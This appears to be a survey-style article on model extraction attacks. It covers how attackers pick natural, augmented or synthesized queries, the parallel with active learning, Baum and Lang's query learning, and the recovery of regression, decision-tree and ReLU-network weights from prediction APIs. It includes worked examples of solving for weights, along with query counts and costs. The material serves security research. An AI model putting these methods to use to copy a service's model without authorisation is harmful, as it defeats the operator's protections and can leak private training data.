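# Synthesized, augmented and natural queries in model extraction attacks

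## What does an attacker choose when choosing queries?

A model extraction attack copies a machine-learning model through its public interface. Many companies keep a model on their own servers and sell its predictions. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and gets the model's answer, usually for a small fee. A customer who stores enough of these input-answer pairs can train a second model on them. The model under attack is called the victim model and the copy is called the surrogate model, though the literature has many other names for both. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, lists a dozen names for the surrogate alone, including substitute, clone and knockoff.

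Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, gave the usual motives for copying a model. A copy lets the attacker avoid per-query charges, can leak private training data, and helps a spammer or fraudster find inputs that a detector will miss. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML and then attacked them from outside. Copying a simple digit classifier took 650 queries and copying a decision tree built on survey data took 4,013, and each copy matched the original on every input they tested. Those models were small, and against large neural networks most attackers train a surrogate on whatever answers they can collect. The result depends heavily on which inputs they send.

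### The loop

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure that these attacks share. The attacker gathers some initial inputs, sends them to the victim and stores the answers. The attacker then picks an architecture and training settings for the surrogate and trains it on the stored input-answer pairs. In each further round, the attacker produces more inputs, often with the help of the partly trained surrogate, sends them to the victim, stores the new answers and trains the surrogate again. The rounds end when the attacker reaches the query budget, which is the maximum number of inputs the attacker can send.

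Some attacks use only one round of queries. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied text classifiers and question-answering models by preparing all their queries in advance and training on the answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) alternated between querying and training for several rounds. Their attack on a digit classifier can start from ten images of each digit, and every round makes one new image from each image already in the set, doubling the set. When Juuti and colleagues ran this attack for ten rounds, they ended with 102,400 inputs, of which 0.1% were real images.

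### Where the inputs come from

A natural query is a real input that the attacker sends unaltered. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sent photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.3 million images, to a classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. For text, a natural query might be a Wikipedia sentence sent to a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The collection from which the attacker takes these inputs is called the query pool.

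An augmented query is a real example that the attacker has changed. Papernot and colleagues started with a few real digit images, called the seed set, and changed the value of every pixel by a small fixed amount in a direction computed from the surrogate. This method is called Jacobian-based augmentation. Krishna and colleagues used a cruder method on text. Their victim model classified whether one sentence follows from another, so they took a line from their Wikipedia text, replaced three of its words at random ("voyage" became "descent", "variety" became "officially", "to" became "exhibition") and sent both versions as a pair. The victim labelled the pair an entailment with 99.9% confidence.

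An attacker makes a synthesized query without starting from a real example. The simplest synthesized image is a grid of random pixel values. More elaborate ones come from a search procedure or a generator network that the attacker trains during the attack. For text, Krishna and colleagues drew words at random from a vocabulary. One of their queries began "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", and a sentiment classifier rated it 76.54% negative.

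The categories of synthesized, augmented and natural queries overlap somewhat. In their question-answering attack, Krishna et al. paired a real Wikipedia paragraph with a question assembled from random words in it, so half of the query was natural. Papernot et al. and Juuti et al. both call their altered digit images "synthetic", although each one is derived from a real image.

Other papers divide the attacks in similar ways. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates attacks that expand a small seed sample, attacks that use public substitute data, and "data-free" attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) has only data-based and data-free attacks, and treats curated sets of prompts as the counterpart of a dataset. Oliynyk and colleagues consider how closely the attacker's data resemble the victim's training data, which is separate from whether the inputs are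 real. For a digit classifier, a holiday photograph is a natural query but out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the classifier was trained for. A slightly shifted image of a 7 is artificial but still close to in-distribution. Oliynyk and colleagues decline to rank artificial data against unrelated real data, because so much depends on how the attacker made the artificial data.

### The parallel with active learning

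Researchers in active learning studied a version of this choice long before anyone used it to steal models. In active learning, a program selects which examples to have labelled, because labels are expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes three main settings. In query synthesis, the learner composes an input and requests a label for it. In pool-based selection, the learner ranks a large collection of unlabelled real examples by how informative their labels are likely to be, then requests labels for the best ones. In stream-based selection, real examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to request a label for each. Selection can improve accuracy even when there are few labels. In the survey's example, a classifier that sorted documents about baseball from documents about hockey reached 81% accuracy with 30 labels on the documents it was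 least certain about, compared with 73% with 30 labels on random documents.

In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) put the victim model in the place of the human annotator. They chose query synthesis as the better description of an attacker because an attacker doesn't have to send realistic inputs, and because query synthesis assumes nothing about what data the attacker already has. Their simplest example is a classifier on a line that gives one answer below a threshold and the other above it. To get the error down to ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels with randomly drawn points, but on the order of log(1/ε) with binary search, where each query is the midpoint of the interval that could still contain the threshold.

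Natural queries correspond to pool-based selection if the attacker chooses among them. An attacker who sends the whole pool is doing passive learning with the victim model as the annotator. Augmented queries are, strictly speaking, a form of query synthesis, since the attacker composes them. But the seed set keeps them near real data, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues wanted a setting that doesn't assume access to such data.

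*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions the parallel between model extraction and active learning. It points out that extraction papers report good copies from one or two thousand queries, while active learning research reports less impressive results in the same settings. It attributes most of the attackers' success to the data they already had. If so, attackers partly choose their queries before the attack begins, when they collect data.

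### What comes back, and what it costs

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of detail in a model's answer: the top class alone, the top class with its score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw numbers (logits) from which the model computes those scores. Two terms are enough for most of the literature. A hard label is the top class alone, and a soft label is a probability for every class. With ten classes, a hard label carries at most 3.3 bits, whereas a soft label also shows how close the other classes came.

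Attacks on simple models can need far fewer queries when the model returns confidence values instead of only hard labels. A logistic regression on d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each confidence value gives one equation, so Tramèr and colleagues could solve for the whole model with d + 1 random inputs. With only hard labels, their attacks on multiclass regressions and small neural networks took up to 100 times as many queries.

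Access to probabilities has a smaller and uneven effect when the models are deep networks. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, the surrogate's accuracy without probabilities fell by 0.1 percentage points on sentiment classification and 0.7 points on the sentence-pair task. Juuti and colleagues, training on real seed images alone, found that probabilities raised agreement between surrogate and victim by at most 3 points. But with 50 seed images per class of traffic sign, the share of deliberately misleading images that made the victim predict a class the attacker had chosen rose from 25% to 35% when probabilities were available. Hiding the probabilities therefore does little to stop someone who wants a working copy, but somewhat more to hinder someone preparing a further attack.

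Queries are often cheap. Krishna and colleagues estimated that the 67,349 queries of their sentiment attack cost $62.35, and that their most expensive attack cost about $500. Attackers still have reason to send fewer queries, both to save money and because a long run of odd inputs may alert the operator. Raw query counts are hard to compare between papers because larger victim models generally take more queries to extract, so Oliynyk and colleagues also report queries per parameter of the victim. Neither measure includes unlabelled data that the attacker owns but never sends.

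### Goals and yardsticks

Jagielski and colleagues sort attackers by what they want from the surrogate (the copied model). V(x) is the victim's top class on input x, S(x) is the surrogate's, and y is the true label.

An accuracy attack maximises the probability that S(x) = y on real examples of the task, so the attacker wants S to be right even where the victim is wrong. A fidelity attack maximises the probability that S(x) = V(x) on some chosen distribution of inputs, including those where the victim is wrong. The two goals conflict on the victim's errors. Functional equivalence is far stricter and requires both models to give identical outputs on every possible input, realistic or not. Even then their weights can differ, because in many networks one can rescale or reorder the neurons without changing any output.

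Experimenters report four measurements:

| Yardstick | Inputs | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Real test data | The surrogate gives the true label |
| Test agreement | Real test data | Surrogate and victim give the same label |
| Uniform agreement | Points drawn evenly from the whole input space | Surrogate and victim give the same label |
| Transfer rate | Adversarial examples built on the surrogate | The example also fools the victim |

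An adversarial example is an input with a small deliberate change that makes a classifier err. Papernot and colleagues cared most about producing these, and state that they did not design their method to maximise the surrogate's accuracy. A neural network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built on their surrogate. Such transfer rates need a baseline because they rise with the size of the permitted change, and random noise can also cause errors. Juuti and colleagues found that noise with the same maximum size per pixel as their crafted changes made a digit classifier err 7.5% of the time.

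"Fidelity" can also be ambiguous. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it in its glossary as a "measure of how closely substitute model matches target model", without specifying which inputs to compare them on. Earlier, Tramèr and colleagues used separate error rates for test data and uniformly random inputs. Even "test agreement" can be calculated in different ways. Juuti and colleagues average an F-score over classes, so that rare traffic signs count as much as common ones, while Jagielski and colleagues count matching labels.

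### Why the yardsticks come apart

Measured agreement between a surrogate and its victim can depend heavily on the test inputs. Suppose the victim sorts numbers between 0 and 1 into two classes, with a threshold of 0.500, and the surrogate's threshold is 0.505. They disagree only between the two thresholds, an interval 0.005 long, so uniform agreement, measured on numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1, is 99.5%. If the real data instead lie evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, that interval covers a quarter of the 0.02-wide range, and test agreement is 75%.

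Accuracy depends on the true dividing point, which neither figure contains. If it is 0.500, the victim scores 100% and the surrogate 75%. If it is 0.505, the scores are reversed. The surrogate is then the more accurate model, but it is an equally poor copy of the victim in both cases.

The transfer rate also varies independently. Suppose the attacker takes real inputs on which both models agree and pushes each one just across the surrogate's boundary. Inputs from below pass 0.500 on the way and fool the victim too, but inputs from above stop just below 0.505, where the victim's answer has not changed. Two thirds of the examples transfer. If the attacker instead moves each input a fixed 0.01 towards the boundary, every example that fools the surrogate also fools the victim.

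On this line, binary search guarantees 99.5% uniform agreement after seven queries. Guaranteeing 99.5% test agreement takes thirteen, because the attacker has to place the boundary within 0.0001. Six extra queries matter little in one dimension, but an image has thousands of dimensions, and there the difference can use up the whole query budget. Juuti and colleagues tested a method from Tramèr and colleagues that starts with random inputs and then searches between them for the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the classifier's answer changes. After 102,400 queries against a digit classifier, it had the best uniform agreement of the attacks compared, but its test agreement was 6.3%, worse than random guessing among ten digits. Papernot and colleagues' method reached 95.1% test agreement with the same number of queries. Tramèr and colleagues' method was at a disadvantage, since the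 largest network in their 2016 experiments had 2,225 parameters and this victim had 486,011.

Test agreement can also be higher than uniform agreement. Suppose the invented victim switches back to its first answer at 0.9, far from any real data. A surrogate with one boundary, at 0.500, then has 100% test agreement and 90% uniform agreement. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar gap on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They trained surrogates on the same victim-labelled data with different random seeds and found 93.4% agreement on test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs. The training data determined most of the surrogates' answers near that data, but many of their answers elsewhere depended on the random seed.

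An attacker also needs a way to decide which version of the surrogate to keep. An attacker with a query pool can hold back part of it and measure agreement there, which uses up some queries, but one without real data can measure little besides uniform agreement. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) treats this as a practical weakness of attacks that rely on generated inputs, because the surrogate's accuracy rises and falls during the attack and the attacker cannot tell which version was best without in-distribution data.

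## Why did learners that invented their own questions fail with human teachers?

In a membership query, a learner chooses any input and a teacher gives that input's class. In the early 1990s, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang of the NEC Research Institute used such queries to train neural networks. Their method worked very well when a computer program answered the queries but failed when people did. This matters for model extraction because an attacker who invents inputs is making membership queries to the victim model.

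*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives the formal definition. The learner wants to identify an unknown subset of all possible inputs. It picks any input and asks the teacher (called the "oracle" in this literature) whether that input belongs to the subset, and the teacher answers yes or no. In the paper's poker example, the inputs are pairs of hands, and the unknown subset contains the pairs in which the first hand beats the second. The learner might ask about a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, even if nobody has dealt those hands, and the teacher would answer no.

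Angluin already saw that inventing questions could be difficult in practice. To ask an expert about a particular combination of features, a program learning to recognise tumours would have to compose a complete simulated X-ray. She suggested that questions about general descriptions might suit such cases better than questions about single invented images.

### Baum's algorithm

Baum wanted to train threshold networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so it divides the input space in two along a flat plane. The output unit classifies an input according to which side of each plane it lies on. Finding weights that fit a set of labelled examples is NP-hard even with two hidden units, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every large problem. *Neural net algorithms that learn in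 polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) proposed using membership queries to avoid this difficulty. Baum expected such queries to be available for most problems of interest, for example by asking a human expert.

Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* describes the method for a learner that is copying an existing network. The learner takes one example from each class. Because the target network gives the two examples different outputs, at least one of its planes must cross the line between them. The learner finds a crossing by binary search, each time keeping the half of the line whose ends have different classes. Twenty queries locate it to within about a millionth of the line's length.

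The learner then moves the crossing point slightly in various directions and searches for the plane again each time. In a space of n dimensions, n points on the plane give n equations, and solving them gives the weights of that hidden unit. At twenty queries a point, a hidden unit with 200 inputs takes roughly 4,000 queries. The learner repeats the procedure with other pairs of examples to find other planes, then fits the output weights to the labelled examples.

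Baum proved that this finds enough of the planes when the target has at most four hidden units. With more units, this is not guaranteed, because several planes can cross the same line and the search may keep finding some of them and never the others.

In practice, query learning did much better than the proof guaranteed. Baum and Lang built random target networks and compared query learning with backpropagation, the standard way to train a network from examples alone. On targets with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, or 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, backpropagation ran for 150 hours and got stuck at 90% accuracy on the training data. Query learning reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, it found at least 197 of the planes in each of five trials and classified at least 98% of new examples correctly.

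They also tried 200-bit parity, where the learner must say whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The learner found only 46 of the target's 200 planes, yet it was right on 99.7% of random strings. Each plane separates strings with one count of ones from strings with the next count up. A random string has about 100 ones, give or take seven, and the 46 planes were those for counts near 100. The learner missed the others because it drew its starting pairs from random strings too, and this barely hurt its accuracy because the test strings rarely had counts far from 100.

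The midpoint between two bit strings is a list containing values such as 0.5, and parity is undefined for such a list. For the parity test, Baum and Lang therefore defined parity as the output of a particular threshold network, which returns an answer for any numbers.

A program computed the answers in all of these experiments. The tests on random networks were in effect model extraction, because the learner used labelled examples and query access to an existing network to build a copy of it.

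### The blurred digits

Baum and Lang also tried the algorithm on handwritten digits, with people as the teachers, and published the attempt in 1992 as *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*. Later papers describe it only briefly and give no error rates. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the algorithm typically asked about a blur somewhere between, say, a 5 and a 7, and that people gave very inconsistent answers. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) reports that many of the query images contained no recognisable character.

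The search itself produces the blurs. If the inputs are pixel values, the midpoint between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7 is the two digits laid over each other at half strength. Every further query moves closer to the place where the answer changes, which is where people are least sure. Angluin and colleagues note that psychologists find people quite inconsistent about the exact boundaries of concepts in general.

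A halving search is also unusually sensitive to a wrong answer. Suppose the 5 lies at 0 on the line, the 7 lies at 1, and the class changes at 0.3. The first query is at 0.5, and the correct answer is "7". If the person says "5", the learner discards everything below 0.5, including the true boundary. Even if every later answer is correct, the search will converge to 0.5. For one hidden unit with 200 inputs, the learner needs 200 boundary points, and it solves for the plane as if each were exact. If each search independently has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 200 succeed is about 13%.

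### Teachers who don't know

Angluin and colleagues responded by changing what the learner may assume about the teacher. In a limited membership query, the teacher answers correctly or says "I don't know". In a malicious membership query, the answer may be wrong. An adversary chooses which inputs get an "I don't know" or a wrong answer, and repeating a question always gets the same reply. The learner therefore has to detect errors by comparing answers to related questions, whereas if errors were random and independent, it could repeat each question and take the majority answer.

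They also relaxed the definition of success. If the teacher answers "I don't know" about an input, the finished classifier may put that input in either class. For example, if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, either label is acceptable.

Under these rules they found efficient algorithms for several kinds of logical rule, including monotone DNF formulas, which are lists of alternative conditions without "not", such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". For monotone DNF formulas, the algorithms also use equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and the teacher confirms it or gives a counterexample. The teacher must always answer these queries correctly. The running time may grow with the total size of the set of inputs that get bad answers. This is reasonable if the teacher has a few blind spots, but there are astronomically many possible blurs between 5s and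 7s.

Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997), in *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, studied a setting closer to the digit problem. They let the teacher answer wrongly, or say "don't care", for any query near the boundary between classes, and assumed that real examples never fall in that region. They extended one of Baum's algorithms to learn a class enclosed by two planes even when the answers near those planes were wrong. The assumption about real examples is plausible for neat digits but less so for hurried ones.

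Later work let the learner adjust to the quality of its teacher. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, Yan and Chaudhuri analysed an algorithm for teachers who may give wrong answers and may also decline to answer. The algorithm learns from the refusals and automatically asks fewer questions when the teacher is better informed.

### Correct answers that don't help

Freund and colleagues use a small guessing game to show that a learner can also fail when every answer is correct. Each input has two parts: a label, 1 or 2, and a number between 0 and 1. Each label has its own secret threshold, and an input's class depends on whether its number is above the threshold for its label. Suppose the learner asks only about inputs with label 1 and always picks the midpoint of the remaining interval. Every answer gives it one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. But half of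 the test inputs have label 2, and it has learned nothing about that label's threshold. If the learner guesses by picking at random among the thresholds it hasn't ruled out, its error starts at one in three and never falls below one in six.

Angluin had given a more extreme case. Suppose the class contains a single secret string of n bits. A learner restricted to membership queries may have to try nearly every string, which for 20 bits means over a million queries. A learner that trains on random labelled examples, and is tested on examples from the same source, needs a number of examples that grows only in proportion to n. It will come across the secret string if the string is common in that source, and if the string is rare, missing it barely raises the learner's error rate.

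The random examples in this case tell the learner about the correct labels and, unlike invented ones, about which inputs it will face later. *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, an earlier paper on the same algorithm by Freund, Seung and colleagues, uses this difference to explain a theorem by Eisenberg and Rivest. They proved that for many natural problems, composing its own queries can't greatly reduce the number of labelled examples a learner needs if it doesn't know the distribution of inputs. An adversary can wait until the learner has finished asking and then concentrate the test inputs in regions it didn't ask about.

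Binary search on a line escapes this result only because the test inputs there are assumed to be spread evenly.

To avoid this problem, Freund and colleagues filtered real inputs instead of composing new ones. Their algorithm, query by committee, receives a stream of unlabelled real examples. For each one, it picks two random rules that fit the answers so far. If the rules agree on the example, the learner discards it. If they disagree, the learner asks the teacher. In the guessing game, the rules soon agree on label 1, so the questions automatically move to label 2. Each question yields about 0.84 bits on average instead of a full bit, but the error now falls exponentially with the number of questions.

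The drawback is that the algorithm needs a large supply of unlabelled examples. It stops only after rejecting more than (1/ε) ln(π²(n+1)²/3δ) examples in a row, where n is the number of questions asked, ε is the error the user tolerates and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, a learner that has asked 50 questions must reject more than 1,200 examples in a row before it stops.

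Freund and colleagues said only that filtering "may avoid" the problem with the digits, and that caution seems about right. The human teachers would see characters that someone had written, but the committee would pick the ambiguous ones, and the analysis assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake.

### When the teacher is a model

A deployed classifier avoids most of the trouble with unreliable answers. A digit classifier returns a digit even for a blur, and normally returns the same digit if it gets the same blur again. Text classifiers do the same with strings of random words. No answer is wrong for an attacker who wants fidelity, since the surrogate is supposed to reproduce whatever the victim returns. If the attacker wants accuracy, the victim's mistakes resemble the errors in Angluin and colleagues' malicious queries, because asking again doesn't correct them. An operator could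 bring the problem back by adding noise to the answers or refusing strange inputs.

Settles describes another case where the teacher wasn't a person and invented queries worked well. A laboratory robot chose and ran its own experiments on yeast. Each query combined a mutant strain with a growth medium, and the answer was whether the yeast grew. The robot's experiments cost a hundredth as much as randomly generated ones. Its invented queries were also relevant, since any mixture it could prepare was a real experiment.

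A digit classifier's customers send it digits, so its answer to an invented blur is useful to an attacker only if it helps predict how the classifier treats digits. It does for a small threshold network, because each hidden unit defines one flat plane, and a learner that locates the plane using blurs has also located it among real digits. The boundary of a more complicated classifier can bend. When Baum and Lang's learner approximated a target with a curved boundary, two interlocking spirals, each plane it found touched the curve at only one place. The learner needed 54 planes on average and still got about 5% of the test points wrong.

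Baum's algorithm had some protection against irrelevant queries because each search ran between two real examples. On parity, this led it to the relevant planes. In the terms used for extraction attacks, its queries were closer to augmented than to synthesized ones. Tramèr and colleagues' line searches can start from random inputs, so they lack this protection.

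## When do invented inputs recover a model, and when do they miss the data?

An attacker doesn't need real examples if they know the formula behind the victim's answers and can solve it for the unknown numbers. Logistic regression is the simplest case. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and turns the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The attacker can convert a returned probability p back into z by computing the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each soft label therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the weights and bias.

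Take a victim with two features, weights 2 and −0.5, and bias −1. Three queries are enough:

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −0.5. The attacker can now calculate the victim's answer for any input. At (10, 30), for example, the log-odds are 20 − 15 − 1 = 4, so the probability is 98.2%. It doesn't matter that (10, 30) is far from all three queries, or whether any real customer resembles (0, 0).

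The queries must be independent. The points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), for example, lie on one line and would reveal nothing about w₂, but random inputs practically never line up like this. Rounding also affects the result slightly. With only the three decimals shown above, the attacker gets weights of about 1.999 and −0.503. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the probabilities of multiclass models to four or five decimals, their attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used labels alone.

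The attacks on two-class logistic regressions took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the victim models on every real and random test input. At Google's prices, each attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so copying a model trained on a billion records takes no more queries than copying one with the same number of features trained on a hundred.

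With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, and the attacker solves them by numerical optimisation. A regression with 530 parameters, trained on census records, took 530 queries to copy perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues used the same method to copy a much larger regression, a face recogniser with 412,160 parameters, in 41,216 queries. The copy's probabilities differed from the victim's by about 0.001.

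Neural networks are harder to recover because the optimisation can settle on parameters that fit the victim's answers fairly well but differ from the victim's own. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 parameters, a model extracted with 2,225 random queries agreed with the victim on 98.68% of test inputs and 97.23% of uniformly random inputs. With five times as many queries, both figures were above 99.9%.

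In one case, an attacker could use queries to recover approximate training data by solving for it. A kernel logistic regression classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples, so those examples are among the unknowns in its equations. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one that stored 20 handwritten digits. Starting from random guesses at the stored images, they solved 50,000 equations in 1,490 unknowns and got recognisable versions of the digits.

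The attacker also needs the right formula. Amazon's service normally sorted each numeric feature into bins before applying the regression, and the bin edges came from the private training data. Tramèr and colleagues had to find those edges before they could write down the equations, so they varied one feature at a time and searched for the values at which the output changed.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sends each input through a series of tests, such as whether size exceeds 40, until the input reaches a leaf with a label and a confidence value. This leaves an attacker no equations to solve, so Tramèr and colleagues used the label and confidence together to identify the leaf each input reached. Starting from a random input, they varied one feature at a time and found each threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contained it.

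The search recovers the whole tree if every leaf has its own fingerprint. A tree for tax records had 318 leaves, all with different fingerprints, and the search copied it perfectly with 101,057 queries. A spam filter had 219 leaves but only 78 fingerprints, so the search could miss a threshold when the leaves on both sides had the same fingerprint. The copy agreed with the victim on 100.00% of uniformly random inputs but on only 87.20% of the test e-mails. The leaves it got wrong must have covered almost none of the input space, but they contained about one in eight of the test e-mails.

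BigML, which hosted the tree, also accepted inputs with some features left blank and returned the answer at the point where the tree tested a blank feature. This let the attackers work down from the top of the tree and raised test agreement to 99.70% with about half as many queries.

### When the victim returns only labels

With hard labels, an attacker can still recover a linear classifier by finding points on its decision boundary. This attack, which Lowd and Meek published in 2005, uses the same halving search as Baum's algorithm. For the two-feature victim above, (0, 0) gets the negative label and (3, 0) the positive one. A search between them converges on (0.5, 0). A second search along the line x₂ = 1 converges on (0.75, 1). The decision boundary is the line through both points, x₁ − 0.25x₂ = 0.5.

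This gives the attacker the victim model's label for every possible input, but not the model's probabilities. Weights of 4 and −1 with a bias of −2 would produce the same boundary but more confident predictions.

These searches use many queries. Lowd and Meek's attack needed about 2,050 queries on average for the models that Tramèr and colleagues had copied with 41. It also works only for linear classifiers with two classes, so Tramèr and colleagues tested three more general strategies. In each one, the attacker trains a surrogate on the victim's labels:

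- In uniform retraining, all the queries are random points.
- In line-search retraining, the attacker uses halving searches to find points near the victim's boundary and trains on all the points queried along the way.
- In adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a first surrogate on random points, then queries points near the surrogate's own boundary, where it is least certain, and retrains. This repeats for several rounds.

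Adaptive retraining can locate the surrogate's boundary without querying the victim. On two-class linear models, its surrogate matched the victim on over 99% of tested inputs after an average of 827 queries, and at small query budgets it beat Lowd and Meek's attack. On multiclass regressions, it outperformed both line search and random points, and line search did no better than random points. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the line searches may have been spread too thinly over the many boundaries between classes.

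Neither method helped much on neural networks. With 100 queries per parameter, or an average of 108,200 per network, agreement was 99.16% on test inputs and 98.24% on uniformly sampled inputs.

### Copying classifiers of tabular data

Some people copy classifiers for legitimate reasons. For example, a bank that has lost the training data for a risk model may want a more transparent version of the model. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020) developed a theory for this situation in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*. The copier gets only hard labels, knows nothing about the training data, and samples inputs from a distribution they choose, with queries that cost almost nothing.

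They argue that copying a model is easier than ordinary learning for two reasons. The victim always gives the same input the same label, so a flexible enough copy can fit every answer perfectly. The copier can also generate as many labelled examples as they like. In principle, the copy's error can therefore shrink to zero.

However, "error" in this argument means the average disagreement between the copy and the original model on the distribution that the copier samples from. Unceta and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution is hard to choose when nobody knows where the training data lay. Matching the training data isn't ideal for their purpose either, because if few real examples lie near the decision boundary, the copy may behave differently from the original there.

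If real inputs are nowhere more than K times as dense as the sampled ones, the copy's error on real inputs is at most K times its error on sampled ones. Suppose the copier samples uniformly and the real data evenly fill the middle half of each feature's range. Then K is 2 for one feature, 4 for two and 1,024 for ten. With ten features, the copier needs an error of about 0.001% on sampled inputs to guarantee 1% on real ones, which may be feasible when queries cost almost nothing. For a small digit image with 784 pixels, K is about 10^236, so low error on random images doesn't guarantee low error on real ones. The bound describes the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

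### Measuring a neural network's weights directly

Some attackers avoid this problem by working out a network's weights instead of fitting a surrogate to its answers. The method applies to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive output, the slope of the network's output stays constant. At a critical point, where one unit switches, the slope changes abruptly by an amount that depends on that unit's weights.

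Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and this output:

3·max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 4)

The first unit switches at (1, 1). As the attacker increases x₁ through this point, the output's slope rises from 1 to 7, a change of 6. If they increase x₂ instead, the slope rises from −2 to 1, a change of 3. The second unit stays on throughout, so it doesn't affect either change. The first unit's weight on x₁ must therefore be twice the size of its weight on x₂.

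To compare the signs of the two weights, the attacker increases both inputs together. The slope goes from 2 to 5, a change of 3. Weights with the same sign would have given a change of 6 + 3 = 9, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The sum is zero at (1, 1), so the bias is −1 on the same scale. One more test shows on which side of zero the unit is active. The attacker never learns the true scale but doesn't need to, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the output unchanged.

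Jagielski and colleagues found critical points by following the output along a random line through the input space. They measured the slope at both ends of an interval, calculated where the two straight segments would meet, and queried that point. If the output matched the calculated value, they had found the only critical point in the interval. This takes a handful of queries, whatever precision the attacker wants. After recovering every hidden unit, they solved for the output weights by least squares.

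Their attack copied networks with one hidden layer. Copying a network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 100% of the test images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and agreement was 99.98%. The attackers used no digits to make these copies. Results were the same for networks of the same size trained on small colour photographs. The attackers also copied a network with 400,000 parameters to 99.31% agreement using about 4.8 million queries, but they corrected some errors in the recovered weights by training on real data.

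*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to deeper networks. The paper compares the attack to breaking a cipher with chosen messages, where the weights are the secret key. The attack recovers the first layer, uses it to work out what reaches the second, and continues layer by layer to the end. Extracting a network with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 371,000 queries, and extracting one with three hidden layers and 1,110 parameters took about 228,000.

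"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" measures success by (ε, δ)-functional equivalence: the outputs of the extracted and original models differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For a digit network with 100,480 parameters, about 3 million queries brought ε down to roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ with δ equal to zero. Because δ is zero, the guarantee covers every allowed input, however the real data are distributed.

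### How far direct recovery has come

The attack by Carlini and colleagues depends on strong assumptions. The attacker must know the architecture, be able to send any list of numbers as input, and get the raw output in 64-bit arithmetic. Precision matters because the attacker calculates slopes from tiny differences between outputs, and small errors in one layer grow in the next.

Researchers have since relaxed some of these conditions. The 2020 attack needed computing time that grew exponentially with the number of units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed this exponential growth and applied its techniques to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. According to *Normal Alignment* (2026), getting from three hidden layers to eight in practice also required a way to handle critical points that attackers had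 assigned to the wrong layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) removes the need to know the architecture, but the attacker still needs unrestricted inputs and complete outputs.

Recovery is more difficult when the model returns only hard labels, because the attacker can't see slopes. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave the first method for this setting in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, and report that recovering a network with 100,000 parameters took several hours on one processor core. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that the method's running time grows exponentially. A later group avoided this growth by using the shape of the decision boundary, which is made of flat pieces and bends wherever a hidden unit switches.

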